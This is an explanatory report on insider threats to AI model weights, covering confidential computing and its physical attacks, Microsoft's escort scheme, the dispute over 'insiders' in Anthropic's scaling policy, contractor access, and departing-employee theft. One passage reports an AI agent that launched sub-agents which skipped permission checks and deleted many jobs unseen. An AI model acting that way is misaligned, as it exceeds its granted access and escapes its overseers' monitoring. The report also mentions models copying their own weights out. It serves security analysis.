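Confidential computing aims to make the host's permissions irrelevant. The chip creates a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory even the operating system and hypervisor cannot read. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software was loaded there. For a lab's weights, the procedure in *Confidential Inference Systems* works roughly as follows:

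1. The lab encrypts the weights and puts them in the provider's storage.
2. The server starts a protected environment, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software inside it.
3. The environment sends the key system a signed attestation containing the fingerprint and a fresh public key.
4. The key system checks that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint matches software the lab has approved.
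5. It encrypts the weights' key so that only that environment can open it, and sends it back.
6. The environment decrypts the weights and runs the model.

If an administrator substitutes other software, the fingerprint changes and the key system does not send the key. The fingerprint identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If the host's programmers build the approved program, they could hide code in it that leaks the weights. The paper therefore recommends that both companies be able to read the source code and check that the finished program matches it.

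Asad and colleagues describe how AMD's version, SEV-SNP, treats the hypervisor as hostile, whatever the cloud company's actual intentions. Administrators cannot read the memory of a customer's machine, but they can still shut it down, because encryption does not prevent someone who controls the power from turning it off.

The same design can exclude the lab's own staff. *C8s* (2026), a proposal for running groups of protected machines, treats the customer's own operators as untrusted, along with the cloud provider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a lab might keep the weights of especially dangerous models out of its own staff's direct reach from the start of training. Staff engineers could then use the model without being able to copy its weights, and would have little more practical access to them than the host's administrators.

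### Extending the protection to accelerators

Both the server's main processor and its accelerators need protection, because the weights are on the accelerators for most of the time they are in use. Some accelerators have their own protected environment and receive the weights encrypted. Others rely on the server's processor to block all other access to them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the second arrangement as "not airtight" because the weights pass from processor to accelerator unencrypted.

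Their 2025 paper did not cover the links between accelerators. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, now protects these links in its newest systems. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* says the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack puts 72 accelerators, 36 main processors and their connections in one protected area. NVIDIA says the protected system runs at up to 98% of the speed of an unprotected one, so a lab has less reason to turn the protection off. In NVIDIA's separate design for rented or shared hardware, the key system releases the model's key only into protected memory.

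NVIDIA also offers a version for AI labs called "Confidential Bare-Metal", in which the lab operates and verifies the machines itself and the infrastructure provider stays "outside the trusted boundary". This would make the provider's administrators outsiders in practice. It is less clear whether a technician with tools and physical access to the rack would be an outsider too.

Labs also use several kinds of chip. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's accelerators as well as NVIDIA's. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the newsletter writer elsiejang1, says that Google's accelerators did not yet support confidential computing, and that a model's weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data center that runs them. Administrators at one provider might therefore be able to read weights that administrators at another cannot.

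### Physical access to a running machine

In October 2025, after similar attacks on older chips, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack on the newest protected environments from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reports that it also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's accelerators, which rely on the main processor's protection. The attacker needs physical access to the machine. An article quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attacker must also have compromised the operating system. A technician with only physical access would therefore need an administrator's help or a stolen login. A hosting company can make the attack harder by giving physical access and administrator rights to different people.

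The chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop such physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) calls them out of scope, as Intel did with earlier attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. The security researcher Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" secure enclaves are supposed to address.

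Both positions are defensible because they concern different promises. A company that wants protection from a hacked hypervisor gets it. A lab told that its host "cannot access" the weights may reasonably think this includes the host's technicians, but the protection doesn't stop a skilled attacker with time at a running server. The boundary can also move. AMD issued fixes for several processor lines in December 2025 after researchers found another flaw that required physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* still places the attack outside the threat model.

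Asad and colleagues defend the exclusion. In their account, a technician's status depends on whether the server is running. A technician who handles a switched-off server is untrusted, but once the server is on, the design relies on the company that houses it to refrain from physical attacks. In most clouds, that is the same company whose administrators the design treats as hostile.

Designers disagree about which attacks a system should withstand. *EnclaveX* (2026), which combines protected processors and accelerators, has a broader scope that includes physical memory probing. It still excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing.

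Two other proposals try to prove where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) combines the chip's attestation with a certificate from the cloud provider, so a customer can check that a server is in the provider's data center, where strangers can't physically access it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) tries to prove that a trustworthy organization manages the machine. Both would help against an outsider who runs a doctored server at home and pretends it belongs to a cloud company.

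Neither proposal helps much with the technician. *TEE Anchor* assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the trusted organization's machines, and *Proof of Cloud* assumes that the provider's data-center side is trustworthy because misconduct would damage its reputation. But a bribed employee may have much less to lose than the provider, as the Coinbase case showed. Both designs therefore still depend on the host's hiring, supervision and locks, even though the chip was meant to make trust in the host unnecessary.

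Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND's two highest security levels call for protected environments that resist physical attack. The chips alone do not appear to meet that requirement, so a lab aiming for those levels would also need a building that few people can enter. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes such a facility, with restricted physical access, fixed software and limited connections. RAND considers it feasible with existing technology but too constrained for general use.

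### The chip maker's people

Confidential computing shifts some of the trust a lab must place in its host to the chip maker. A customer who relies on SEV-SNP trusts AMD to have built the chip honestly, guarded its main keys and written sound firmware. Asad and colleagues call this exchanging trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one". This carries a real risk, as they report that researchers extracted a secret from first-generation chips, which let them forge attestations.

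A few of the chip maker's staff could therefore pose a greater risk than all of the host's administrators. An engineer who signs firmware has no account at the lab and may never have heard of it, but a harmful update could open the protected area on every affected machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this as a supply-chain risk, along with tampering with hardware before it reaches the data center. The lab can do little about the individual engineer, but it can delay updates until others have examined them and set its key system to accept only firmware versions it has approved.

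The imaginary lab's support engineer, who reads diagnostic files, is a smaller and more ordinary risk. Protected environments disable debugging tools and memory dumps because these could expose the weights, but a support engineer needs the information they provide to find a fault. A lab with an urgent breakdown may be tempted to turn debugging back on, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can watch an environment running in debug mode. The lab could more safely reproduce the fault with a harmless model and send the files from that, although some faults may appear only under the real workload.

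### Microsoft's digital escorts

The US Defense Department required people who handled its sensitive cloud data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft, which hosted some of that data, relied on engineers around the world, including in China. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that, to meet the requirement, Microsoft had for nearly a decade used "digital escorts", US staff with security clearances who supervised the engineers and worked on their behalf.

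An engineer in China would open a maintenance request, and an escort in the United States would take it. They met on a video call, and the escort entered the engineer's commands into the government's system. Many escorts worked for staffing companies. One company advertised the job at $18 an hour and required a clearance but only preferred technical skills. An escort there said a team of about 50 handled hundreds of these exchanges a month, and told ProPublica "we really can't tell" whether the work was malicious.

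Microsoft said that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that escorts were trained to protect data. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system said that it provided "a recording and a witness", and that the engineers could disrupt only a limited set of systems. He conceded that an escort would not know if a script with an innocent name did something harmful. ProPublica found no proof that any of the engineers had attacked the government, but noted that it would be hard to know.

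Judged by permission, only the escort was an insider, but the engineer decided what the escort typed into the system. Bishop's ranking method would include both, as it would Chen Li-ming in the TSMC case. Escorting works better at a nuclear plant, where a guard can see a visitor reach for a valve. It works badly when the escort cannot understand what the visitor has written. Federal guidelines for on-site maintenance had already required escorts to be technically qualified.

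Senior Pentagon officials said they had not known about the arrangement, even though the government was a large customer with strict rules. Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement. According to ProPublica, the security plan that Microsoft submitted in 2025 did not mention its operations in China or any foreign engineers. Microsoft also confirmed using a similar arrangement in a cloud service for other parts of the government.

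The rules then changed in stages:

- **July 2025.** Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support Defense Department cloud systems.
- **August 2025.** The Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern, opened an investigation and ordered an outside audit. It left open the use of escorted engineers from other countries, ProPublica reported.
- **September 2025.** New Pentagon requirements limited the work to "personnel from non-adversarial countries". According to ProPublica, escorts now had to understand the technology they were supervising, and logs had to identify both people and record the commands.
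- **December 2025.** President Trump signed a defense law that made the ban statutory. As ProPublica describes it, the law covers both direct and indirect access and requires the Pentagon to brief Congress by June 2026 and then annually for three years.

Accounts of the law differ on whom it excludes. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) says it applies to people physically located in certain countries, while GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) says it applies to those countries' citizens. Only GovWin's reading would bar a Chinese citizen working for Microsoft in Seattle. GovWin adds that the ban applies even when a US citizen supervises the work, which would mean that excluded workers could no longer get access through escorts. The results of the Pentagon's investigation and audit do not seem to be public.

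A lab has less power over a cloud company than the Pentagon does, so it should not assume that its contract describes everyone who works on its machines. It can ask the company where support staff are, who employs them, and whether the person entering a command understands what it does.

### What the technician is to the tenant

The technician is an insider to the cloud host under almost any definition. To the lab that rents from the host, the same person can be an insider, a supplier's employee or an adversary, depending on the task.

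The lab's engineers should treat the host's staff as adversaries when they design encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do this by having each party assume that the others are threats, without implying that anyone is dishonest. The lab's lawyers will treat the host's technicians as a supplier's employees, because the host vets and disciplines them. But when the security team lists who could steal the weights, it should count anyone who can be alone with a running server as an insider, however the lab's published policy classifies such staff.

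Who belongs on that last list depends on the equipment. On ordinary servers it should include the host's administrators, who can read the weights from memory. If the lab controls the keys and the chips protect the memory, most administrators can be left off the list, though they can still shut the model down. The technician stays on the list until the host can show that nobody works on those racks alone.

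## How AI developers' policies and AI rules use the word

In November 2025 Anthropic's staff and one of its critics argued publicly about whether a cloud company's employees are "insiders". Anthropic had promised to protect its model weights from most thieves, but not from some insiders. Its models run in Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's data centers, so whether the promise covered theft by those companies' employees depended on what "insider" meant.

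### The promise and its footnote

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025. It required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The security half of ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

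The policy covers threats from hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, internal employees and untargeted state hacking. It excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with state-level resources.

A footnote to "internal employees" excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from scope. It defines a sophisticated insider as someone with standing access to "systems that process model weights", or who can ask for temporary access to them. Basic insiders, who have no such access, remain in scope. "Sophisticated" therefore refers to access rather than skill. A junior engineer who can request an hour's access to these systems is a sophisticated insider, even if a salesperson without access is a better hacker. The footnote does not define "insider" itself.

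Until that day, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In its public version history, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision. In the policy's changelog, it argues that the weapons threat depends on large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It adds that "the relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model does not change the risk much.

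### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host its Claude models too. His argument runs as follows:

1. Anthropic promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each have such a team, and they do not fall under the exception for about ten groups with state-level resources.
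3. Claude runs in many of these companies' ordinary data centers, so copies of its weights are there.
4. A team with a senior executive's support could get to a running machine and extract the weights.
5. These companies' employees are not "insiders" in the ordinary sense, so the footnote does not exclude them.
6. Anthropic is therefore probably not meeting its commitment.

On the second premise, Habryka argued that the theft would need neither state backing nor a chain of unknown software flaws. He added that if the exception covered Amazon and Google, it would be hard to limit it to about ten groups. For the fourth premise, he relied partly on Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs, which recommends protections that most data centers lacked. An executive could also have the access logs altered or redirect the weights to a different machine.

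He defended the fifth premise by arguing that if everyone at an organization that receives the weights became an insider, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the head of a rival company, and a theft by that person would not break the promise. He thought "insiders" meant Anthropic's employees or, at most, its contractors.

The policy's text mostly supports Habryka on this point. The footnote explains the words "internal employees", and the changelog justifies the exclusion on the grounds that few employees could steal a model. His other evidence is weaker. He had discussed the question with between five and fifteen people, and he asked Claude and Google's Gemini, which agreed with him. He was 75% confident that a neutral judge would side with him.

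Habryka thought an attack was unlikely. He guessed there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk in the following year. He also thought Anthropic had promised too much. He complained that a commitment is of little use if readers cannot tell what it requires of the company.

### Anthropic's replies

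Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where its models run, and that "cloud environments are no different". He said it had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. According to Habryka, Clinton then told him by email that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with his concerns.

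Both statements can be true, because a company that applies the same standard everywhere also applies that standard's exclusions everywhere. But the first statement answers Habryka only if Anthropic also explains whom the exclusions cover at a cloud host.

Some evidence supports what Clinton said about equal protection. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published when the company first applied the standard, requires outside partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-person approval, audit logs and "insider threat protections". This suggests that Anthropic regarded a host's staff as the host's insiders and expected the host to manage them. The report also mentions cloud providers as possible targets of a supply chain attack on Anthropic. Its examples of physical attacks are office break-ins and coercion of employees, and do not include theft by the people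 who run a data center.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, took a different approach and said the threat was out of scope under the May update. He had searched for "insider risk" and found CISA's definition, which seemed to support a broad reading. He also thought people with authorized access formed a natural category wherever they worked, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons and a company already has an interest in limiting their number and vetting them.

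CISA's definition includes vendors' staff with authorized access, so Karnofsky's reading was reasonable. But CISA wrote the definition to help organizations decide whom to watch, and that doesn't by itself justify using it to determine whom an organization's promises exclude.

Karnofsky also doubted the second premise. He did not believe that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners with executives' approval, or that executives were likely to approve such a theft until AI was far more capable. Both he and Habryka thought the commercial damage would be enormous if anyone found out, but Habryka compared it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which a company did take a very large risk.

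### Who has access, and to what

The two men then disagreed about how many people counted as sophisticated insiders. Habryka understood Karnofsky's definition to cover about 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the readers he had asked had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that more people inside Anthropic than outside it would meet the definition, and that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights.

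Habryka and Karnofsky were counting different groups. Because the footnote refers to "systems that process model weights", Habryka counted people who could physically or digitally reach the machines. Karnofsky counted people with permission to access the weights themselves. He said he had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean this group, and that he had asked around but still did not know why the footnote referred to systems instead. Neither explained how he had reached his figure, and Anthropic did not publish one.

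Karnofsky's clarification changed the dispute. On his view, the imaginary lab's technician is not a sophisticated insider, because the technician doesn't have permission to read the weights. He later wrote that he considered partners' employees with physical but not authorized access to be in scope, and that his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He added that the judgment was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security.

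Habryka could accept most of that reading and still think Anthropic was in breach, because people who are in scope must be unable to steal the weights. The remaining disagreement was factual and concerned his fourth premise. Karnofsky guessed, though he was not confident, that someone who could log in to the machines but had no permission to access the weights would find it quite difficult to take the weights. Another participant cited the outside review of Amazon's Nitro System. Habryka answered that data centers were not yet built to resist a skilled team with unlimited physical access.

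Habryka's reading of "insider" is the better one, but he did not prove a breach. Published attacks on protected chips support his claim about a skilled team, but nobody outside these companies could establish whether there was a breach without knowing how each host had set up its machines.

Habryka proposed that Anthropic repair the policy by stating openly that it excludes major cloud providers, using a different word for the people it excludes, or at least defining "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version.

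### How a wide definition can shrink a promise

The dispute shows how a wide definition of "insider" can extend a lab's insider program and shrink its security commitment. If the lab counts its cloud host's technician as an insider, the program covers the technician. But if the commitment excludes insiders from the possible thieves it names, a theft by the technician would no longer break it.

The effect is smaller in Anthropic's policy, because the policy excludes only insiders with access to the relevant systems. Calling a data center receptionist an insider would make no difference, since basic insiders are still in scope. The difference is greatest for people who work for someone else and can get close to the weights. The table applies three readings of the footnote to the people they affect most, as if the imaginary lab had adopted the same policy.

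| Does the footnote exclude this person from the promise? | Insiders are the lab's own people | Insiders are anyone with access to the systems | Sophisticated insiders are people authorized to access the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vendor's tester | Unclear | Unclear, since using a model means using such a system | No |
| Engineer who resigned yesterday | Unclear | Yes | Depends on when permission ended |
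| Cloud host's technician | No | Yes | No |
| Cloud host's executive | No | Yes, if the executive can get into the data center | Probably not |

The middle reading would suit an insider program well because it includes everyone who could get at the weights, but it makes the weakest public commitment of the three. The reading based on authorized access makes a stronger commitment, but it is too narrow for an insider program because it misses the technician. A lab that uses one definition for both will therefore weaken either its program or its commitment.

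A stronger promise is only better if the lab can keep it. If a lab cannot stop its host's executives from stealing the weights, it is right to exclude them explicitly from its promise, because that gives customers and governments accurate information. But a reader who takes "insiders" to mean employees will think the lab is protected against people it has excluded.

### The wording in 2026

Under RSP 2.2, Anthropic itself would resolve cases like this one. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of the policy, and aim to clarify the wording in the next update.

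The next update, version 3.0, completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. It dropped the detailed ASL-3 requirements, and Anthropic now describes its security in periodic risk reports. *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, still includes corporate espionage and excludes sophisticated insiders, whom it defines by access to "systems that process model weights". It still does not say whether a cloud host's staff can be insiders. It also lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services among the places where Claude runs, so nearly all of Habryka's argument still applies.

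Anthropic's reason for the exclusion did change. In May 2025 it said the risk did not warrant protection against these insiders. In February 2026 it said that defending against them, and against the most capable states, "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The first reason depends on how dangerous the models are, so it weakens as they improve. The later statement is more useful to a reader who wants to know how safe the weights are, because in it Anthropic admits that its security falls short.

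The security controls in the February report also fit employees better than a host's staff. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems that contain them. Neither control does much to stop a technician with tools, who doesn't need to log in. Limits on how fast data can leave the network are more relevant, since the weights of a large model take up several terabytes, but these limits don't affect someone who carries a copy out of the building.

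*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the second report, states that sophisticated insiders remain out of scope and that Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently withstand them or the most capable states. The second report lists ten controls but redacts caveats on six without identifying which.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, uses much broader language about insiders. It recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers make a strong case that "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO".

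A wide definition strengthens this policy because insiders are among the people the developer must guard against. The definition names the chief executive, whom a definition based on logins could miss. It also names contractors but not a cloud host's staff, who would count only as "other insiders".

This language is a recommendation to the whole industry, though, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it on its own. In the same passage, it adds that companies under a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Google competes with Anthropic and is also one of its hosts, so under such a regime Anthropic could stop planning for theft by Google. If the regime worked, that would resolve much of Habryka's worry, but it would not address the risk of a Google technician acting alone.

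In the section on its own plans, Anthropic says it will keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for concerning behavior by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves".

The August report shows that Anthropic's monitoring was incomplete. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody knew about these agents until the jobs disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company's monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive computers.

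If Anthropic applied the wider meaning of "insider" to its security promise, a model with lasting access to the systems that process weights would count as a sophisticated insider. Oddly, the promise would then not cover a model that copied its own weights to an outside computer. Anthropic addresses that danger separately, in the part of its risk reports on sabotage by AI.

Under version 3.4, an outside reviewer could also read parts of a risk report that most of Anthropic's engineers cannot, without having any access to the weights. Anthropic must share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, while the rest of its regular-clearance staff see a version with minimal redactions. When Anthropic commissions a full outside review, it may withhold from the reviewers only what the law or its legal rights require.

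### Contractors on an internal setting

The largest group of outsiders in Anthropic's reports is the contractors who talk to its models and rate the answers, like the imaginary lab's data worker. They never had access to the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the August report's disclosure that the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms these contractors used from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they exchanged about 133 million messages with the models.

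The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. RSP 2.2 describes internal users as "our employees" and requires Anthropic to set criteria, such as vetting, before it gives other trusted users a model with weaker safeguards. The contractors were not employees, and their vendors had vetted them instead of Anthropic. Anthropic says many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable weapons makers it worries about. The setting in effect gave the contractors insiders' access, although no policy had made them insiders.

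Anthropic later had a model search the conversations. Apart from its own teams' work and deliberate tests, the model flagged 62, and staff who read them found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it concedes that one of its vendors could probably have hired someone with bad intentions. It also says it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February report.

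The August report also gives Anthropic's account of what appears to be the Mythos incident that Bloomberg reported in April. A few contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. Anthropic says it cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Since nobody took any weights, a policy that mentions insiders only in connection with weight theft covers neither case. The rule on who may use a model without its filters matters more for these contractors.

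### Other developers and RAND's levels

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The listed versions of these two companies' frameworks have not led to a public dispute like Habryka's, and one reason may be that they draw the line differently.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) gives examples of the security controls the company expects to need, including planning for insider threats and for supply chain weaknesses. A cloud host's technician could come under either heading, but the classification matters less here because both are threats to plan for. However, this approach makes it hard for an outsider to tell when OpenAI has fallen short.

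Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025), refers to the five security levels proposed in RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. The third level, SL3, is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL3 is easy to confuse with Anthropic's ASL-3, which is not meant to stop the insiders best placed to steal the weights.

RAND doesn't use the word precisely either. A participant in the discussion of Habryka's post searched the report and found that SL3 aims to reduce risks from insider threats "(e.g., company employees)". The "e.g." implies that other people can be insiders too, but the same reader noted that the report mentions only employees almost everywhere else. RAND's levels include insiders among the attackers to stop, so a developer that adopts SL3 promises more if it reads the word broadly. Google also owns many of the data centers it uses,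 so it directly employs many of the people who, in Anthropic's case, would work for a hosting company.

### The EU code and California's law

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories that develop the most capable models to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. They must include insider threats, but have some freedom to decide how capable an insider to plan for.

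The Code calls for background checks on contractors as well as employees if they have, or could reasonably get, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. Like Anthropic's later policy, it also treats AI models as a possible insider threat. For data centers, it relies mainly on protecting the machines by limiting physical access to people who need it and, where appropriate, using confidential computing. These measures apply to a data center technician whether or not anyone calls them an insider. Developers may use other measures that achieve the same goals.

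California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, avoids the question in another way. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties. Because the requirement covers both groups, a developer cannot escape it by reclassifying its hosting provider's staff. Anthropic says the framework it published under the law covers how it protects model weights.

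The law requires a developer to describe its security practices and follow them, but sets no minimum level of security. A developer could comply while admitting that its host's executives could take the weights. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers a much narrower group, employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. The vendor's tester might be the first to notice that a model is dangerous, but would have to look for protection in other laws.

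## Departing employees and access that outlasts the job

The engineer who resigned from the imaginary lab yesterday no longer has a job there, but the engineer's account still opens the model weights. Departures often leave gaps like this because they happen in stages:

1. The person decides to leave, perhaps after accepting another job. The employer usually doesn't know yet.
2. The person gives notice, or the employer dismisses them.
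3. On the last day, the person hands in a badge and a laptop, and the employer should close their accounts.
4. Later, someone discovers what still works. It may be an administrator with a checklist or the person who left.

Until the last day of the job, an employee who steals data can use valid access, and the login looks like any other. After that, they need residual access to get back in, meaning accounts, keys, devices or shared passwords that still work after the job ends. Closing accounts promptly prevents much of the later harm but does nothing about files they have already copied.

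### Theft before the last day

*Insider Threat Study* (Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore, 2008), a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, describes several thefts by people about to leave their jobs. A sales representative accepted a job elsewhere but told his supervisor that he had turned it down. Over the next month he forwarded more than 100 confidential emails to his home computer, then resigned. Two days before resigning to join a competitor, a product developer copied hundreds of files from projects he didn't work on. His employer found the evidence in his computer's logs after he left.

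A third man resigned in anger after the company refused him a raise and a transfer. The company made most people leave as soon as they resigned, but he got on well with the owner and stayed for two more weeks. He used the time to steal company information, until his supervisor noticed a file transfer in progress and stopped it. He still had permission to be there, so he would be an insider under even the narrowest definitions.

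xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleges a similar theft by Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*, the complaint says that Li worked on components across all of xAI's technology, uploaded confidential data to his personal storage on July 25, 2025, and resigned three days later. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that he had sold about $7 million of shares three days before he quit. xAI also says that he admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present.

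If those dates are right, Li took the data three days before he resigned, while he was still an employee with very broad permission. Closing his account when he resigned would not have stopped him.

xAI sued Li on August 28, 2025 and sued OpenAI separately the next month. In June 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the OpenAI suit permanently. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She regarded questions about a candidate's past projects as a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. Her ruling was about OpenAI's conduct, and the claim that Li took the data belongs to xAI's separate suit against him.

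### Where the 30-day window comes from

The exit window is the period around a departure when an employer watches most closely for theft or sabotage. Many security teams set it at 30 days, a figure that comes from CERT's collection of cases. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) reports that in 48 cases of intellectual property theft, more than half of the thieves took at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving. In the paper, intellectual property means any information that an organization owns and wants to keep secret.

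They then looked at the time between each thief's last confirmed theft and last day at work, and estimated that an employer who reviewed a departing employee's final two months would catch about 70% of such thieves.

Both percentages cover only people who stole, so they can't be used to estimate how many leavers steal. All the cases also reached US courts, which excludes thieves whom nobody caught. The 70% estimate depends on a large assumption, that a reviewer who looks at the right weeks will recognize the theft. Moore and colleagues left distinguishing theft from ordinary work to future research, and they knew of no organization that had tried their method.

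Dawn Cappelli, who worked on CERT's studies, told Silicon UK that most of the thieves she had studied were technical people who took what they were working on, at work, during normal hours and with authorized access. At the imaginary lab, a staff engineer who copies training code before resigning may look much like one who copies it to fix a bug.

The method also assumes that most of the harm comes after the person leaves, so finding the theft any time before the last day is soon enough. This may be true of a customer list that a salesperson plans to use at the next job. The assumption is less safe for model weights, because a thief can pass on a copy within hours, and finding the theft helps the lab only if it can still recover every copy.

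People who cite the 30-day window also measure it from different dates. Moore and colleagues count back from the day the person leaves. Cappelli advised employers to look back 30 days once they learn that someone has resigned. The security company Cyderes, in *Insider Threat Profiles*, describes a 60-day window from 30 days before departure to 30 days after. If an employee gives two weeks' notice, a 30-day review that counts back from the last day starts 16 days before the notice, while Cappelli's starts 30 days before it.

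Cappelli's version works better for theft, because people often steal after deciding to leave but before telling anyone. About 65% of the thieves in an older report covered by Infosecurity Magazine had accepted a job with a competitor or started their own company when they took the material. An employer that starts recording only when someone gives notice will miss thefts committed before then. To catch them, it has to log everyone's activity, then examine a leaver's recent activity more closely. Under Cappelli's version, a review of Li's account would have covered July 25.

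BetaNews' *12 percent of employees take IP with them when leaving a job* (2022) reports that DTEX, a company that investigates insider threats, found that 12% of employees took sensitive intellectual property when they left. DTEX based its research on hundreds of insider threat investigations. Employers usually investigate people they already have some reason to suspect, so the share among all leavers could be much lower.

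### Former staff in the Secret Service and CERT studies

The best-known figures on former employees come from a series of studies that the Secret Service and CERT began in 2002. The researchers looked for cases in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and included only incidents in the United States between 1996 and 2002. They traced each incident back from the damage to when the person first thought of it.

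Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005), in *Insider Threat Study*, examined 49 incidents in which the attackers mainly aimed to sabotage an organization or harm a particular person. Most of the attackers were former employees, according to the U.S. Secret Service's *Secret Service and CERT Release Report Analyzing Acts of Insider Sabotage*. Most had also received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired, and most acted at least partly out of revenge.

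The later study by Kowalski and colleagues covers 52 incidents at technology and telecommunications companies, involving 57 people. It includes fraud and theft as well as sabotage, and gives more detail about access.

| Status at the time of the incident | Share |
|---|---|
| Current employee or contractor | 53% |
| Former employee or contractor | 47% |
| Had authorized access | About 50% |
| Employer had already disabled the person's access | 29% |
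| Employer had not disabled access after the job ended | 23% |

The last three figures add up to slightly more than 100%, perhaps because of rounding.

A definition limited to current authorized access, like NIST's, would exclude about half of these attackers. Some of them got back in through accounts their employers had forgotten to close, and slightly more had lost their access and found another way in. An organization using this definition would record both groups as outsiders, although it had once trusted them all and many knew its systems well. CISA's and CERT's definitions cover past access, so they would count both groups as insiders.

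More of the former employees who attacked had resigned (41%) than had been fired (37%). Former employees also made up 88% of the attackers who used remote access, as one would expect of people who no longer worked on site.

These numbers come from a time when companies kept most of their systems in their own offices, so they don't show how common such attacks are now. The studies also can't establish that former employees are more dangerous than current ones, because the researchers did not know how many people had left the same companies without doing harm.

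The sabotage study and the technology study are not independent evidence, because some incidents appear in more than one of the four reports in their series. The reports' counts add up to 160 incidents, but the researchers identified only 149 cases.

### Where residual access hides

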